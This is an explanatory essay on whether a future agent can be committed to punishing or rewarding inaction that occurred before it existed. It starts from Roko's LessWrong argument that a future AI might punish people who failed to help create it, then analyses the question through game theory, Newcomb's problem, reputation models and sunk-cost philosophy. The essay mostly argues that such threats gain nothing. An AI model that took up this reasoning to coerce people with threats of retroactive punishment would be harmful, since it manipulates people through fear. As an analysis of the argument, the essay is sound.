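# Commitments by agents that do not yet exist, and the point of punishing past inaction

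## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An agent that does not yet exist may one day be able to reward or punish people for what they did, or failed to do, before it existed. A new state may try officials of the old regime under laws it has just passed. A company may pay, or decline to pay, someone who worked for it before its founders registered it. In each case, one party makes a decision, another then comes into existence, and the new party rewards or punishes a decision that nobody can change. Can anything commit the new party in advance to doing so? Would it have any reason to follow through once the decision is over? Does the prospect of reward or punishment give the earlier party a reason to decide differently?

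A July 2010 post on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and decision-making, made the question known. In it, a user called Roko argued that a future artificial intelligence might punish people who knew they could help create it but did not. The forum's later account of the argument calls the earlier party Alice and the later one Bob, though neither has to be a machine for the question to arise.

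### Alice and Bob

Alice decides whether to help with something that will benefit Bob, who does not exist yet. Helping costs her 10 and is worth 100 to him. Once Bob exists, he learns whether she helped. In the punishment version, he can then punish her for not helping, at a cost of 50 to her and 5 to him. In the reward version, he can pay her 20 if she helped.

| Version | Alice | Bob | Alice's total | Bob's total |
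|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | helps | does nothing | −10 | 100 |
| Punishment | does not help | does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Punishment | does not help | punishes | −50 | −5 |
| Reward | helps | pays | 10 | 80 |
| Reward | helps | does not pay | −10 | 100 |
| Reward | does not help | does nothing | 0 | 0 |

Alice would help in either version if she were sure that Bob would do his part, and Bob would like her to be sure. But by the time he can act, punishing leaves him 5 worse off than doing nothing, and paying leaves him 20 worse off.

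The numbers represent everything each of them cares about, not only money. The 5 already includes any pleasure Bob would take in revenge and any strong concern he has for fairness. At first, we assume that Bob will exist whatever Alice does, so her help improves his life but doesn't cause him to exist. We also assume that they interact only once and that nobody else will learn from how Bob behaves.

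### What it means for Bob to be bound

The word "bound" covers two situations. Bob is constrained if something makes the act happen, whatever he then prefers. He is obligated if it would be wrong for him not to act, though nothing forces him to. Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, was constrained, and he would have wronged nobody by slipping the ropes. Someone who promises to repay a friend's loan is obligated, but if no court will enforce the loan, the friend has only the borrower's conscience to rely on. Law often turns obligations into constraints. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a work of game theory first published in 1960, points out that a company's "right" to be sued is really a power to make promises, because without it few people would lend to the company or sign a contract with it.

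The difference matters for Bob because people usually acquire obligations of this kind by promising, and he has promised nothing. A constraint doesn't require his consent, so others could in principle build one before he exists.

A commitment, or precommitment, is a step taken now that makes a later action certain or more likely, even if the agent will then prefer otherwise. In the strongest case, the commitment is binding, and the later self carries out the plan without deciding again. Follow-through means carrying out a threat or promise after the conduct it was meant to influence is over.

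A puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka shows that an intention is weaker than a commitment. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You do not have to drink it to be paid, because whether you get the money is settled before the afternoon. If you see this clearly, you will struggle to form the intention, since it is hard to intend to do something you are confident you will not do. A contract that imposed a large enough fine for not drinking would solve the problem, so Kavka's terms exclude outside incentives.

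A commitment is also different from a prediction. Other people may correctly predict what Bob will do even though he hasn't committed to anything. Schelling's example is a threat to fight if attacked, or to cut one's price if a competitor does. If the speaker would do this anyway, he is only informing the other side of incentives that already exist. Conversely, a commitment that nobody hears about doesn't change other people's predictions, and so doesn't change their conduct.

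Suppose two people suspected of a robbery agree beforehand that neither will confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains why the agreement is worthless if each would gain by breaking it and nothing enforces it. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk. Bob cannot make even an unenforced promise before he exists. Someone else can make an announcement on his behalf, but Alice learns something from it only if the speaker can influence what Bob will do or knows something about it.

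### Credible threats, backward induction and sunk costs

A threat or promise is credible when others have good reason to expect the agent to carry it out. Schelling was chiefly interested in threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after it. Such a threat can still be worth making, because making it can achieve the threatener's aim and carrying it out cannot. If the threat fails, his only motive for carrying it out is his commitment to do so, which he has to set up in advance. He can stake his reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or delegate the task to an agent who is paid only for carrying out the threat and bears none of the other losses. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sorts such methods by whether they reduce the threatener's freedom of action, change the payoffs he will face, or manipulate risk.

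According to Slantchev, a threat can be credible without hurting its target more than the person who carries it out. In Schelling's example, a driver threatens to smash an old car with a new one, and the threat may succeed if the other driver believes it. Bob's punishment would make Alice lose ten times as much as he does, but that ratio does not make him credible, because Alice still has to judge whether he will accept a loss of 5 to punish her.

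Schelling also thought that a threat should attach to visible deeds and leave as little as possible to judgement, since both sides will want a way out when it is time to carry out the threat. This is difficult with inaction, because someone has to judge how much help would have been enough, and by when. The problem doesn't arise in the example, where an agent either helps or doesn't.

Game theorists test credibility by backward induction. They solve a game from its last move to its first, assuming that each player does what is best for them at each move. In the example here, the two suspects appear again, but they choose in turn, and the second sees what the first did. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both refuse, they get two years each. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Going free scores 4, two years scores 3, five years scores 2 and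 ten years scores 0.

The later suspect does better by confessing, whatever the partner has done. If the partner has refused, confessing brings 4 and refusing brings 3. If the partner has confessed, confessing brings 2 and refusing brings 0. The earlier suspect can foresee this, and so expects 0 from refusing and 2 from confessing. Both therefore confess and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept the agreement. Letting the later suspect see that the partner has kept it does not help, because by then the later suspect has nothing further to gain by keeping it too.

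Backward induction is a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Such a set can include a threat that a player would never want to carry out, as long as the threat works and so never has to be carried out. Backward induction rules out such threats because it also tests what players would do at points the game never reaches. The strategies that pass form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that from every point in the game onwards, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

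Some philosophers have found a paradox in the method. In a longer game, a player may have to work out what to do at a point that only an irrational opponent could have brought about, while still assuming that this opponent will choose rationally from then on. The problem does not arise for Alice and Bob, because Bob moves last and does not need to predict what Alice will do.

The idea of a sunk cost, a cost already paid that no present choice can recover, leads to a similar attitude to the past. Doody reports in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* that business and economics textbooks warn readers not to let such costs influence a decision. The money spent on a half-built factory is gone whether or not the firm finishes the building, so only the costs and returns still to come should count. Bob's loss is not strictly a cost he paid, since he only went without the 100 that Alice's help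 would have brought him, but it is similar in that spending 5 on punishment will not recover it.

Doody denies that the textbook rule holds in general, as does Bass in *Sunk Costs*. Bass defines honouring a sunk cost as treating the fact that one has incurred it as a reason for action, apart from any expected consequences. He argues that if this were always irrational, other common, uncontroversial practices would be irrational too.

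### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, about whether an agent should always treat the past as settled. You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected you to take both. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which 99% of her past predictions were right.

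Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected effects. Let *p* be the probability that the opaque box is full. Taking it alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The predictor has already acted, so nothing you do now can change *p*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. If you learned that you had taken one box, you could infer that the million was very probably there, so that act is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore favours taking one box.

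Both calculations weight outcomes by their probabilities and differ only in which probability they use. An evidential theorist uses the probability that the box is full given that you take it alone. A causal theorist uses the probability that the box would be full if you were to take it alone, which is the same as the probability that it would be full if you were to take both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces this formulation to Robert Stalnaker.

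People who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the problem is unusual because the predictor rewards irrationality. They can agree that someone who expects to face the problem should develop a disposition to take one box before the prediction is made, while insisting that the rational act is to take both once the boxes are on the table. On this view, it can be worth acquiring a disposition to act irrationally. Bob faces the same difficulty, but he also had no earlier time in which to acquire a disposition.

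In logical decision theories, which include timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly they must give the same answer to the same sum. An agent who reasons this way regards "I take one box and she predicted it" and "I take both and she predicted that" as the likely possibilities, so it takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the charge that the problem rewards irrationality, because the predictor pays for the predicted act, however the agent arrives at it, and any agent is free to choose that act. On their account, such an agent needs no binding precommitment.

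Functional decision theory agrees with EDT only in part. In one example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. On the standard reading of EDT, one should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Causal and functional theorists both say to smoke. Functional theorists say so because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of the agent's decision.

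Alice plays the predictor's role in the example. She acts on a forecast of what Bob will do, and he chooses after she has acted. Her help corresponds to the million, and what Bob gives up by punishing or paying corresponds to the $1,000 that a one-boxer leaves behind. The match is imperfect because Alice may be a far worse forecaster than the predictor, and because Bob knows what she did, as if both boxes were transparent. The second difference matters because, according to LessWrong's *Newcomb’s Problem*, defenders of logical decision theories cite the transparent version as a case where EDT no longer recommends what the richest agents do.

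### Four views of what Bob will do

One view is that punishing past inaction gains nothing. Alice has already made her decision and punishing her would cost Bob 5, so if he cares about the effects of his acts, he won't do it. Causal decision theory and backward induction both lead to this conclusion. By the same reasoning, he won't pay the reward, which would cost him 20.

Others hold that the past itself gives reasons to act. Bob may have reason to pay Alice out of gratitude, or to punish her because she deserves it, regardless of the consequences. Bass's defence of honouring sunk costs has the same structure. On this view, there can be reason to reward a favour without there being reason to punish a failure to do one, since someone who declines to do a stranger a favour may have done nothing wrong.

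Schelling's work on threats suggests that an agent can bind itself in advance, in which case its reasons at the time of acting matter much less. But to influence Alice, Bob would have to bind himself before she decides, and he does not exist yet at that point.

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation an agent might meet. Logical decision theorists can claim that the best policy binds an agent even without any act of commitment. On this view, Bob punishes or pays because an agent with that policy does better overall than an agent without it, even though the act itself leaves him worse off.

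The views differ on whether Bob needs a reason that still holds when he acts, whether someone must act beforehand to give him one or make one unnecessary, and how much Alice must know. If Bob punishes Alice because she deserves it, he has a reason even if she never imagined that he would exist. But if he punishes her because the policy is beneficial, he has a reason only if she could have foreseen him well enough for the policy to affect what she did.

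## The view that punishing past inaction gains nothing

If Bob cares only about the effects of his actions, he won't think it worthwhile to punish Alice or pay her. Alice can foresee this, so it affects her choice too.

### Solving the game from its last move

In the punishment version, Bob moves after Alice has declined to help. Punishing her would leave him with −5 and doing nothing would leave him with 0, so he does nothing. Alice can work out in advance that he will not punish her. Helping would leave her with −10 and not helping leaves her with 0, so she does not help, and both end with 0.

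In the reward version, Bob moves after Alice has helped. He has 100 if he keeps his money and 80 if he pays her, so he keeps it. Alice foresees that helping would leave her with −10, so again she does not help. This time both are worse off, since she would have ended with 10 and he with 80 if she could have relied on him to pay.

The result depends only on Bob being worse off if he punishes Alice. Her help could be worth a million to him, and he would still lose 5 by punishing her. If he were indifferent, Alice could not use backward induction to predict his choice. If he gained by punishing her, he would do it whether or not the prospect of punishment had ever influenced anyone.

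According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky thought the most obvious problem with Roko's argument was that carrying out the threat would use up resources and gain the future agent nothing.

The threat and the promise both fail, but the threat comes closer to working. It is a Nash equilibrium for Alice to help and for Bob to plan to punish her if she doesn't. Alice would go from −10 to −50 by refusing, and Bob can't gain by changing his plan, since he already has his 100 and never has to carry out the punishment. The equilibrium is not subgame perfect, because if Alice did refuse, Bob would do better not to punish her. The promise is not even part of a Nash equilibrium, because Bob has to pay whenever Alice helps, and he would gain 20 by planning not to.

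According to Econlib, the economist Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965 to rule out equilibria that make no economic sense. Schelling's idea of a threat that nobody should believe had been intuitive but hard to formalise, according to Kamiński (2017).

Alice may not be sure that Bob will choose what is best for him. Rosenthal's *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (1981) describes a choice between a certain sum and a gamble on a stranger, who picks either nothing for both players or a million dollars for the first player and one dollar for himself. Most of the people Rosenthal asked would settle for a certain sum below a million, even when he described the stranger as very sensible. He concludes that a player should assign a probability to the other's move, as with a chance event. By that reasoning, Alice should help if she thinks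 Bob is more than 20% likely to punish her for not helping, or more than 50% likely to pay her for helping. But her uncertainty gives Bob no reason to do either. If she doesn't help, he still gets −5 from punishing her and 0 from leaving her alone.

### Time inconsistency

Economists meet this problem in public policy and call it time inconsistency. The plan that is best at the outset includes a step that is no longer best when the time comes to take it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, call a policy consistent if the decision in each period is the best one available then, given past decisions and assuming later ones will be made the same way. They argue that consistent policies generally achieve less than the best plan would.

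Kydland and Prescott use patents as an example. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, which raises prices for everyone else. Before the invention exists, the prospect of that monopoly encourages people to invent. Once the invention exists, the research is over and granting the monopoly only does harm, so a government that does what is best at that moment will refuse the patent. Inventors who expect this will invent less. Kydland and Prescott note that few people would take a policy of refusing patents seriously. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the encouragement to inventors against the loss to consumers.

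The patent corresponds to Bob's reward, and another of their examples is closer to his threat. A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, and nobody would live there if people were sure that the government would never protect the houses. But once the houses are there, dams and levees are worth their cost. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams and levees.

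A two-period version of their argument shows what the later policymaker leaves out. She takes people's earlier decisions as given and considers only what her policy will do from now on. The best plan made at the outset would also count a further term:

(effect of the later policy on the earlier decision) × (effect of the earlier decision on the final outcome)

The policymaker's choice matches the best plan only if one of these factors is zero. Neither is zero for Alice and Bob, because a reliable threat would change Alice's decision and that change would be worth 100 to Bob. But Alice's decision is already fixed when Bob chooses, so he has no more reason to count the term than the policymaker has.

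Kydland and Prescott argue that the problem arises because nothing makes the policymaker take into account how expectations of her policy influenced people earlier. She is not short-sighted, since she considers the effects of her decision on the entire future. The problem arises even when everyone agrees on what the policy should achieve.

In their main example, inflation, the problem remains even when everybody predicts correctly. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. A policymaker who takes expectations as given will therefore be tempted to let prices rise. People anticipate this and expect higher inflation, so inflation rises but unemployment stays at its natural rate. A government that was forced to keep prices stable would have the same unemployment without the inflation.

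Kydland and Prescott propose replacing discretion with rules. Their advice is for someone who can act before the inventors decide, or before people form their expectations. It gives a policymaker who still has discretion no reason to grant a patent on an invention that already exists. Bob arrives too late to follow it.

### Punishing one person to influence others

Governments honour old patents, and the forward-looking view can explain why. Inventors who are still deciding what to work on can see what happens to existing patents. If a government cancels one, it saves consumers some money today, but it also lowers what those inventors expect their own patents to be worth. The same reasoning can justify punishment. Bob cannot undo what Alice did, but punishing her may change what other people do next.

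Defending punishment by its effect on future behaviour is an old idea. In Plato's *Protagoras*, the sophist Protagoras argues that only someone taking mindless revenge, like a wild beast, punishes a wrongdoer for the wrong itself. A person who punishes with reason knows that he cannot undo the deed, and aims to deter the offender and those who see the punishment from doing the same. Plato gives a similar reason for penalties in *Laws*. Since "that which is done can never be undone", he hopes that penalties will lead the offender and the onlookers to hate injustice.

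The passage in *Laws* separates compensation from punishment. A thief must first compensate the victim and then undergo a further penalty. The difference matters here because Bob recovers nothing by punishing Alice. If he could collect 100 from her at a cost of 5, he would have an ordinary forward-looking reason to do so, even with nobody watching.

Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, made deterrence part of a general theory of government. In the text published as *The Utilitarian Theory of Punishment*, he describes the business of government as promoting happiness "by punishing and rewarding". The more an act tends to disturb that happiness, judged by the balance of its good and bad consequences, the greater the demand for punishing it. Punishment causes pain, so it too counts as an evil unless it prevents something worse. Punishing Alice harms her by 50 and Bob by 5. If Bob counts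 only his own losses, he needs the punishment to bring him more than 5 in later help. A legislator who weighs both people's losses equally needs it to do more than 55 worth of good.

On this account, Alice's failure to help is useful to Bob because it gives him an occasion for a demonstration, whether or not she deserved to suffer. Critics of Bentham argue that this reasoning could even justify punishing someone the state knows to be innocent, if doing so deterred enough other people. Those who think punishment must depend on what a person did will regard that as a fault in the theory, much as defenders of honouring sunk costs reject the rule that only future effects count. But their objection concerns whether Bob ought to punish, and it does not show that he would gain by punishing when nobody else is going to react.

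### The chain store and its last town

Even with an audience, deterrence can collapse. Selten showed this in 1978 with a game about a chain store that has branches in 20 towns. In each town one local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. The competitors decide one after another, each having seen everything that happened before. If a competitor enters, the chain can share the market peacefully or start a price war that hurts them both. Rosenthal gives the payoffs for each town:

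| Competitor | Chain store | Competitor's payoff | Chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| enters | shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| enters | fights | 0 | 0 |
| stays out | has nothing to decide | 1 | 5 |

Fighting the early entrants to deter the rest seems like the obvious strategy for the chain. Suppose it plans to fight in the first 17 towns and share in the last three. If the plan deters all 17 competitors, the chain earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of them enter anyway and the chain fights them, it earns 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41, compared with 40 from sharing every market.

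Backward induction leads to the total of 40. In the 20th town there are no later competitors to deter, so the chain prefers 2 from sharing to 0 from fighting, and the last competitor enters. In the 19th town, the chain shares too, because a price war would cost it 2 and could not change what happens in the 20th. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every competitor enters and the chain never fights.

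Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that even if the chain had somehow fought every competitor so far, the next one should still expect it to share. They attribute this to common knowledge that sharing is the chain's best reply to entry, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. Past behaviour then carries no information about what the chain will do. The argument also needs a last town. With an endless series of competitors, a credible threat to fight can be part of an equilibrium, although many other equilibria exist.

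Selten did not think that sensible people would play this way. He found the deterrence strategy more convincing and attributed the conflict to the limits of human reasoning, since people can follow the backward argument and still decide by routine or by imagining how events might unfold. Kamiński reports that the chain-store game and others like it, together with experimental evidence, greatly reduced the appeal of backward induction in some games. This criticism is weaker for the original Alice and Bob game, because predicting Bob takes only one step.

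### A small doubt about the punisher

Two papers published together in 1982 restore deterrence while keeping the players rational. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson 1982), the competitors are not quite certain what the chain wants. It may be weak and lose by fighting, as in Selten's game, or it may be tough and prefer fighting to sharing the market. The competitors start with a small probability that the chain is tough and revise it as they watch what the chain does.

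A tough chain always fights, so if the chain ever shares a market, competitors conclude that it is weak and all of them enter from then on. A weak chain therefore has a reason to fight early. The price war costs it money now, but sharing would cost it the income from every later town where a competitor would otherwise have stayed out.

Kreps and Wilson calculate how much doubt this takes. Suppose a competitor stays out if the chance of a price war is above one half. With *n* towns left, including its own, it stays out if the probability that the chain is tough is greater than (1/2)ⁿ. When more than ten towns remain, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chain is tough is enough to keep the competitor out, because even a weak chain is certain to fight to protect its reputation.

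Such a small doubt is enough because the probability that the chain is tough at least doubles each time the chain fights a competitor that has entered. A competitor enters only if it thinks a price war is at most 50% likely, and a tough chain is certain to fight. The probability cannot exceed 100%, so it can double only a few times. If it starts at one in 1,000, at most ten competitors can have any chance of entering, however long the series is.

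Near the end, a weak chain sometimes gives in to a competitor. Suppose three towns are left and the competitors think there is a 10% chance that the chain is tough. In equilibrium, a weak chain fights one time in three, so the chance of a price war is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, and the competitor enters. If the chain does fight, the probability that it is tough rises to 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%, which is just enough to make the next competitor indifferent between entering and staying out.

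Alice and Bob's payoffs fit the same model if other people face Alice's choice after her, one at a time, each having seen how Bob treated those before. Each person helps if she thinks the chance of punishment is above one in five, because she loses 10 by helping and 50 if she is punished. An ordinary Bob will certainly punish a refusal if people's suspicion that he likes punishing is above (1/5)ⁿ, where n is the number of people still to decide after the one who refused. With five people after Alice, this threshold is one in 3,125, so an initial suspicion of one in 1,000 is enough for him to punish her. He loses 5 by doing so, but protects a reputation that can bring him 100 from each later person. If Alice can foresee this, she should help.

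Kreps and Wilson also consider a chain that discounts the future. Applied to Bob's payoffs, their result means that he gives up on deterrence at the first refusal only if he values each round at less than 1/21 of the one before it.

In Milgrom and Roberts's main model, the chain definitely loses by fighting in any single town, but competitors allow a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. They can then use its past behaviour to predict its future behaviour, so even a chain that follows no such rule can gain by acting as if it did. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the threat keeps some of its power to deter, while the probability that the chain ever has to fight falls to zero. Milgrom also suggested to Kreps and Wilson that the threat could still deter if every competitor knew exactly what the chain wants, provided that they were unsure whether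 the others knew it.

Rosenthal restores deterrence in another way. He assumes that people sometimes fail to choose what is best for them, and do so more often when less is at stake. If the last competitor isn't sure that the chain will share, entering is worth a little less to it, and the chain has slightly more to gain by fighting in the town before. These effects build up with each earlier town, until most competitors stay out.

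The results in all three papers depend on assumptions about how onlookers interpret what they see. Kreps and Wilson get their result by ruling out beliefs on which fighting would make the chain seem less tough. If those beliefs are allowed, there are equilibria in which even a tough chain backs down. They also consider a single competitor who can enter repeatedly and may itself be the kind that never gives in. Each side then keeps fighting, hoping the other will yield, and both can lose money for some time. If Bob faces someone with a reputation for refusing threats, punishing her may start a similar contest.

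### Where the exception runs out

Punishing Alice can benefit Bob only if someone will later make a choice that matters to him. If she is the last person whose help he could use, he is in the same position as the chain in its 20th town. He may also have become so powerful, or have so completely achieved what he wanted, that nobody's cooperation is worth 5 to him. In either case, he would gain nothing by punishing her, even if thousands of people watched.

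There may also be many later choices, made by people who have no way to learn what Bob did. In the reputation models, every competitor sees all the earlier moves. If Bob punishes in secret, he loses the same 5 and nobody learns from it. Bentham valued punishments that look more painful than they are, because deterrence depends on what observers believe. Taken further, the same reasoning favours a punishment that Bob only pretends to carry out. If onlookers know that he could be pretending, reports of punishment will not impress them, and he has to show them something he could not easily fake.

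Even with an audience, Bob's treatment of Alice cannot change what anyone expects if everyone is sure that he dislikes punishing, everyone knows that everyone is sure, and they all know which round is the last.

A further difficulty is that Alice declined to help before Bob existed. By the time he can punish anyone, everybody who could have helped him before he existed has already decided. Punishing her cannot deter more of that inaction, so it has to deter something else, such as refusing him now. It does so only if onlookers think the two cases are similar enough that his response to one indicates how he will respond to the other. If they don't, Bob would do better to pardon everything that happened before he existed and begin his reputation with the first refusal after he came into existence. He could still deter inaction like Alice's if other agents like him do not yet exist but will,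 if the people who could help them take his conduct as a sign of what those agents will do, and if he cares whether they receive that help.

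## The view that the past gives reasons of its own

If nobody is left to deter, any reason Bob has to punish Alice must come from what she did, regardless of the consequences. The rule against honouring sunk costs seems to exclude any such reason.

Bass explains the rule by comparing two couples driving to a resort. Halfway there, both couples realise they would rather spend the weekend at home. One couple has paid a non-refundable $100 deposit. The other paid no deposit but set out with $100 less, so the couples now have the same money, preferences and prospects. The couple without a deposit should obviously turn back. If a rational choice depends only on what people now have, what may happen and how likely it is, the couple with the deposit should turn back too.

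A similar comparison challenges the view that Bob has a reason to punish Alice. A second Bob, whose Alice never had a chance to help him, could also spend 5 to make her lose 50, but he has no reason to do it. The original Bob differs only in that his Alice had the chance and refused. Anyone who thinks he has a reason to punish her must explain why her refusal matters now that he can't change it.

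### How much sunk costs influence people

In practice, people often treat money they cannot recover as a reason to act. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested this at the Ohio University Theater. The ticket seller charged the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket one of three prices, chosen at random, and explained the discounts as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer left out six people buying as couples, since partners would decide together whether to go. They collected the colour-coded ticket stubs after each play.

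| Price paid | Buyers | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 (full price) | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Once they had their tickets, everyone could see the same plays at no further cost, so the price should not have affected how often they went. In the first half of the season, the people who had paid in full went more often. But the groups were small, and the differences were significant only on a one-sided test and disappeared in the second half. Oddly, a $7 discount had no more effect than a $2 discount.

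The questionnaires gave a clearer result. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company developing a plane invisible to radar, when a competitor had just brought out a better one. If the company had already spent $10 million and the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students chose to finish it. If it had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 chose to put $1 million into the idea. Optimism may explain some of this difference, since another group, asked about the nearly finished plane, put its chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, while those asked about the new proposal said 34.

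Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, reviewed 98 effect sizes and described the research as fragmented and sometimes controversial. They separate decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about continuing a project, such as the plane. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated three studies from a 1996 paper by Arkes on people's reluctance to be wasteful. They replicated two, and in one of these the participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason.

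That fits Arkes and Blumer's own explanation that people carry on because they don't want to appear wasteful. But a dislike of waste gives Bob no motive to punish Alice, because he put nothing into getting her help and punishing her would use up a further 5.

### A known tendency as a commitment

Robert Nozick, who published Newcomb's problem, defended honouring sunk costs in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). Walton (2002) quotes his example in *The Sunk Costs Fallacy or Argument from Waste*. Nozick thinks it would be good to go to many plays and concerts this year, but he knows that he will often feel too lazy to leave the house on the night. He buys the tickets in advance, even though he could get them at the door, because he won't want to waste the money and so will go more often. The Prindle Institute (2022) points out that the same tendency can convince a sceptical friend. If she knows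 that you hate to waste a ticket, she has good reason to believe you will attend once you show her that you have bought one.

Steele (1996), in *Nozick on Sunk Costs*, replies that the economists' rule still holds. According to Walton, Steele argues that buying the ticket changes the later decision, because Nozick no longer has to pay to get in on the night of the concert. Even a person who ignored sunk costs completely would therefore go more often with a ticket than without one.

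Steele's point explains why ticket holders attend more than other people. It does not explain the theatre experiment, in which everyone had a ticket and those who had paid more still went more often at first. If that result is sound, the price itself had some influence, and Nozick could use that influence to get himself out of the house. But this would show only that the tendency is useful, and a weakness is still a weakness when someone sensibly exploits it. Brian Weatherson (2004), in a post on the blog Crooked Timber, is also wary of the strategic argument. He compares it to throwing one's steering wheel out of the window to win a game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The stunt is neat when it works, but a small change in circumstances can make it a very bad strategy.

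The strategy also depends on other people expecting the tendency. *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* reports two preregistered experiments in which participants predicted that sunk costs would bias human adults, children and robots, but not babies or raccoons. Their predictions closely followed whether they thought each kind of agent could see an action as wasteful. People could therefore expect this bias of Bob even if he were not human.

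Bob would, however, have to sink a cost into the threat before Alice decides. Walton gives an example from Jon Elster, a theorist of precommitment, in which an electronics firm buys equipment to show its rivals that it is serious about a market. Bob cannot buy anything before he exists. He also hasn't made a threat that he could now feel he must honour. Even if he had, it's doubtful that carrying it out would count as honouring a sunk cost. Matt Weiner, commenting on Weatherson's post, notes that deciding to make a threat is different from deciding to make it and follow through.

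### Making earlier efforts count

Thomas Kelly defends a different way of caring about the past in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes his central definition, that redeeming other people's past efforts means acting so that those efforts were not in vain. If volunteers spent years collecting money for a hospital and then died, the people who finish building it redeem the volunteers' efforts.

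*Sunk cost fallacy* (2020) describes Kelly's reply to the objection that past efforts matter only because they help us predict the future, perhaps by indicating how close a project is to success. Kelly imagines that you already know how each of your options will turn out, so the past is no longer useful as evidence. Kelly thinks you could still need to know about the past to tell which option would redeem someone's sacrifice.

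Critics worry about what this view could justify. *The ‘sunk-cost fallacy’*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, argues that withdrawing from Vietnam became harder as casualties rose, because people felt that leaving would devalue the lives already lost. Staying led to thousands more dead and wounded. Weatherson finds Kelly's idea interesting but wants a fuller theory of which past acts are worth redeeming. His example of one that nobody needs to redeem is the decision by the Boston Red Sox, a baseball team, to hire Tony Clark. The team kept playing him long after it was clear that he would not justify his $5 million salary.

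Even if Kelly is right, his argument does not apply to Alice's refusal, because she made no effort that Bob could redeem. Suppose other people did help, and each gave up 10 to do so. If Bob is enjoying the benefits, their efforts have already succeeded, and he doesn't make them more successful by punishing someone who refused. If their work is unfinished, he can redeem it by finishing it. The argument would favour punishment only if someone had made sacrifices to bring the punishment about, for example by spending years documenting who had refused. Bob would then have some reason not to let that work go to waste, but we would still have to ask whether it was worth doing.

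Kelly's argument doesn't clearly support paying Alice in the reward version either. If she helped, Bob already has the 100 she worked for, so her effort was not in vain, whether or not he pays her.

According to Doody, sunk costs influence us because we want to tell a flattering but plausible story about ourselves. He defines diachronic misfortune as ending up with an outcome that is worse, by your own standards, than one you could have had by choosing differently earlier. If you buy a $100 opera ticket and then stay at home, you have plainly suffered it, since you could have stayed at home and kept the money. If you go, people may think you wanted to go all along. Doody thinks that is why we feel pressure to use the ticket. We feel no such pressure to wear a rented raincoat on a sunny day, because wearing it would only draw attention to the mistake.

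Doody reports some evidence for this, which he calls scant. In several studies, the sunk-cost effect shrank when experimenters made it obvious that investing more would be worse than never having invested, so that carrying on could no longer hide the mistake. He argues that it is reasonable for creatures who depend on others' cooperation to want to hide such failures, since doing so helps them look like good teammates.

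An economist could accept all of this and still keep the rule. If you care about how you look, going to the opera brings you something you want, and the $100 only helps to explain why. Doody raises the worry that he may have defended something other than honouring sunk costs. That would be like arguing, he says, that poking yourself in the eye can be rational because someone might pay you a lot to do it.

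Bob has no such story to protect, because diachronic misfortune requires an earlier choice of one's own that could have gone differently, and he did not exist when Alice refused. He can suffer it only through something he does later. If he announces that he will punish everyone who refused and then finds it too burdensome, backing down will make him look weak or fickle. He could have avoided that by announcing nothing, and the announcement comes too late to influence Alice.

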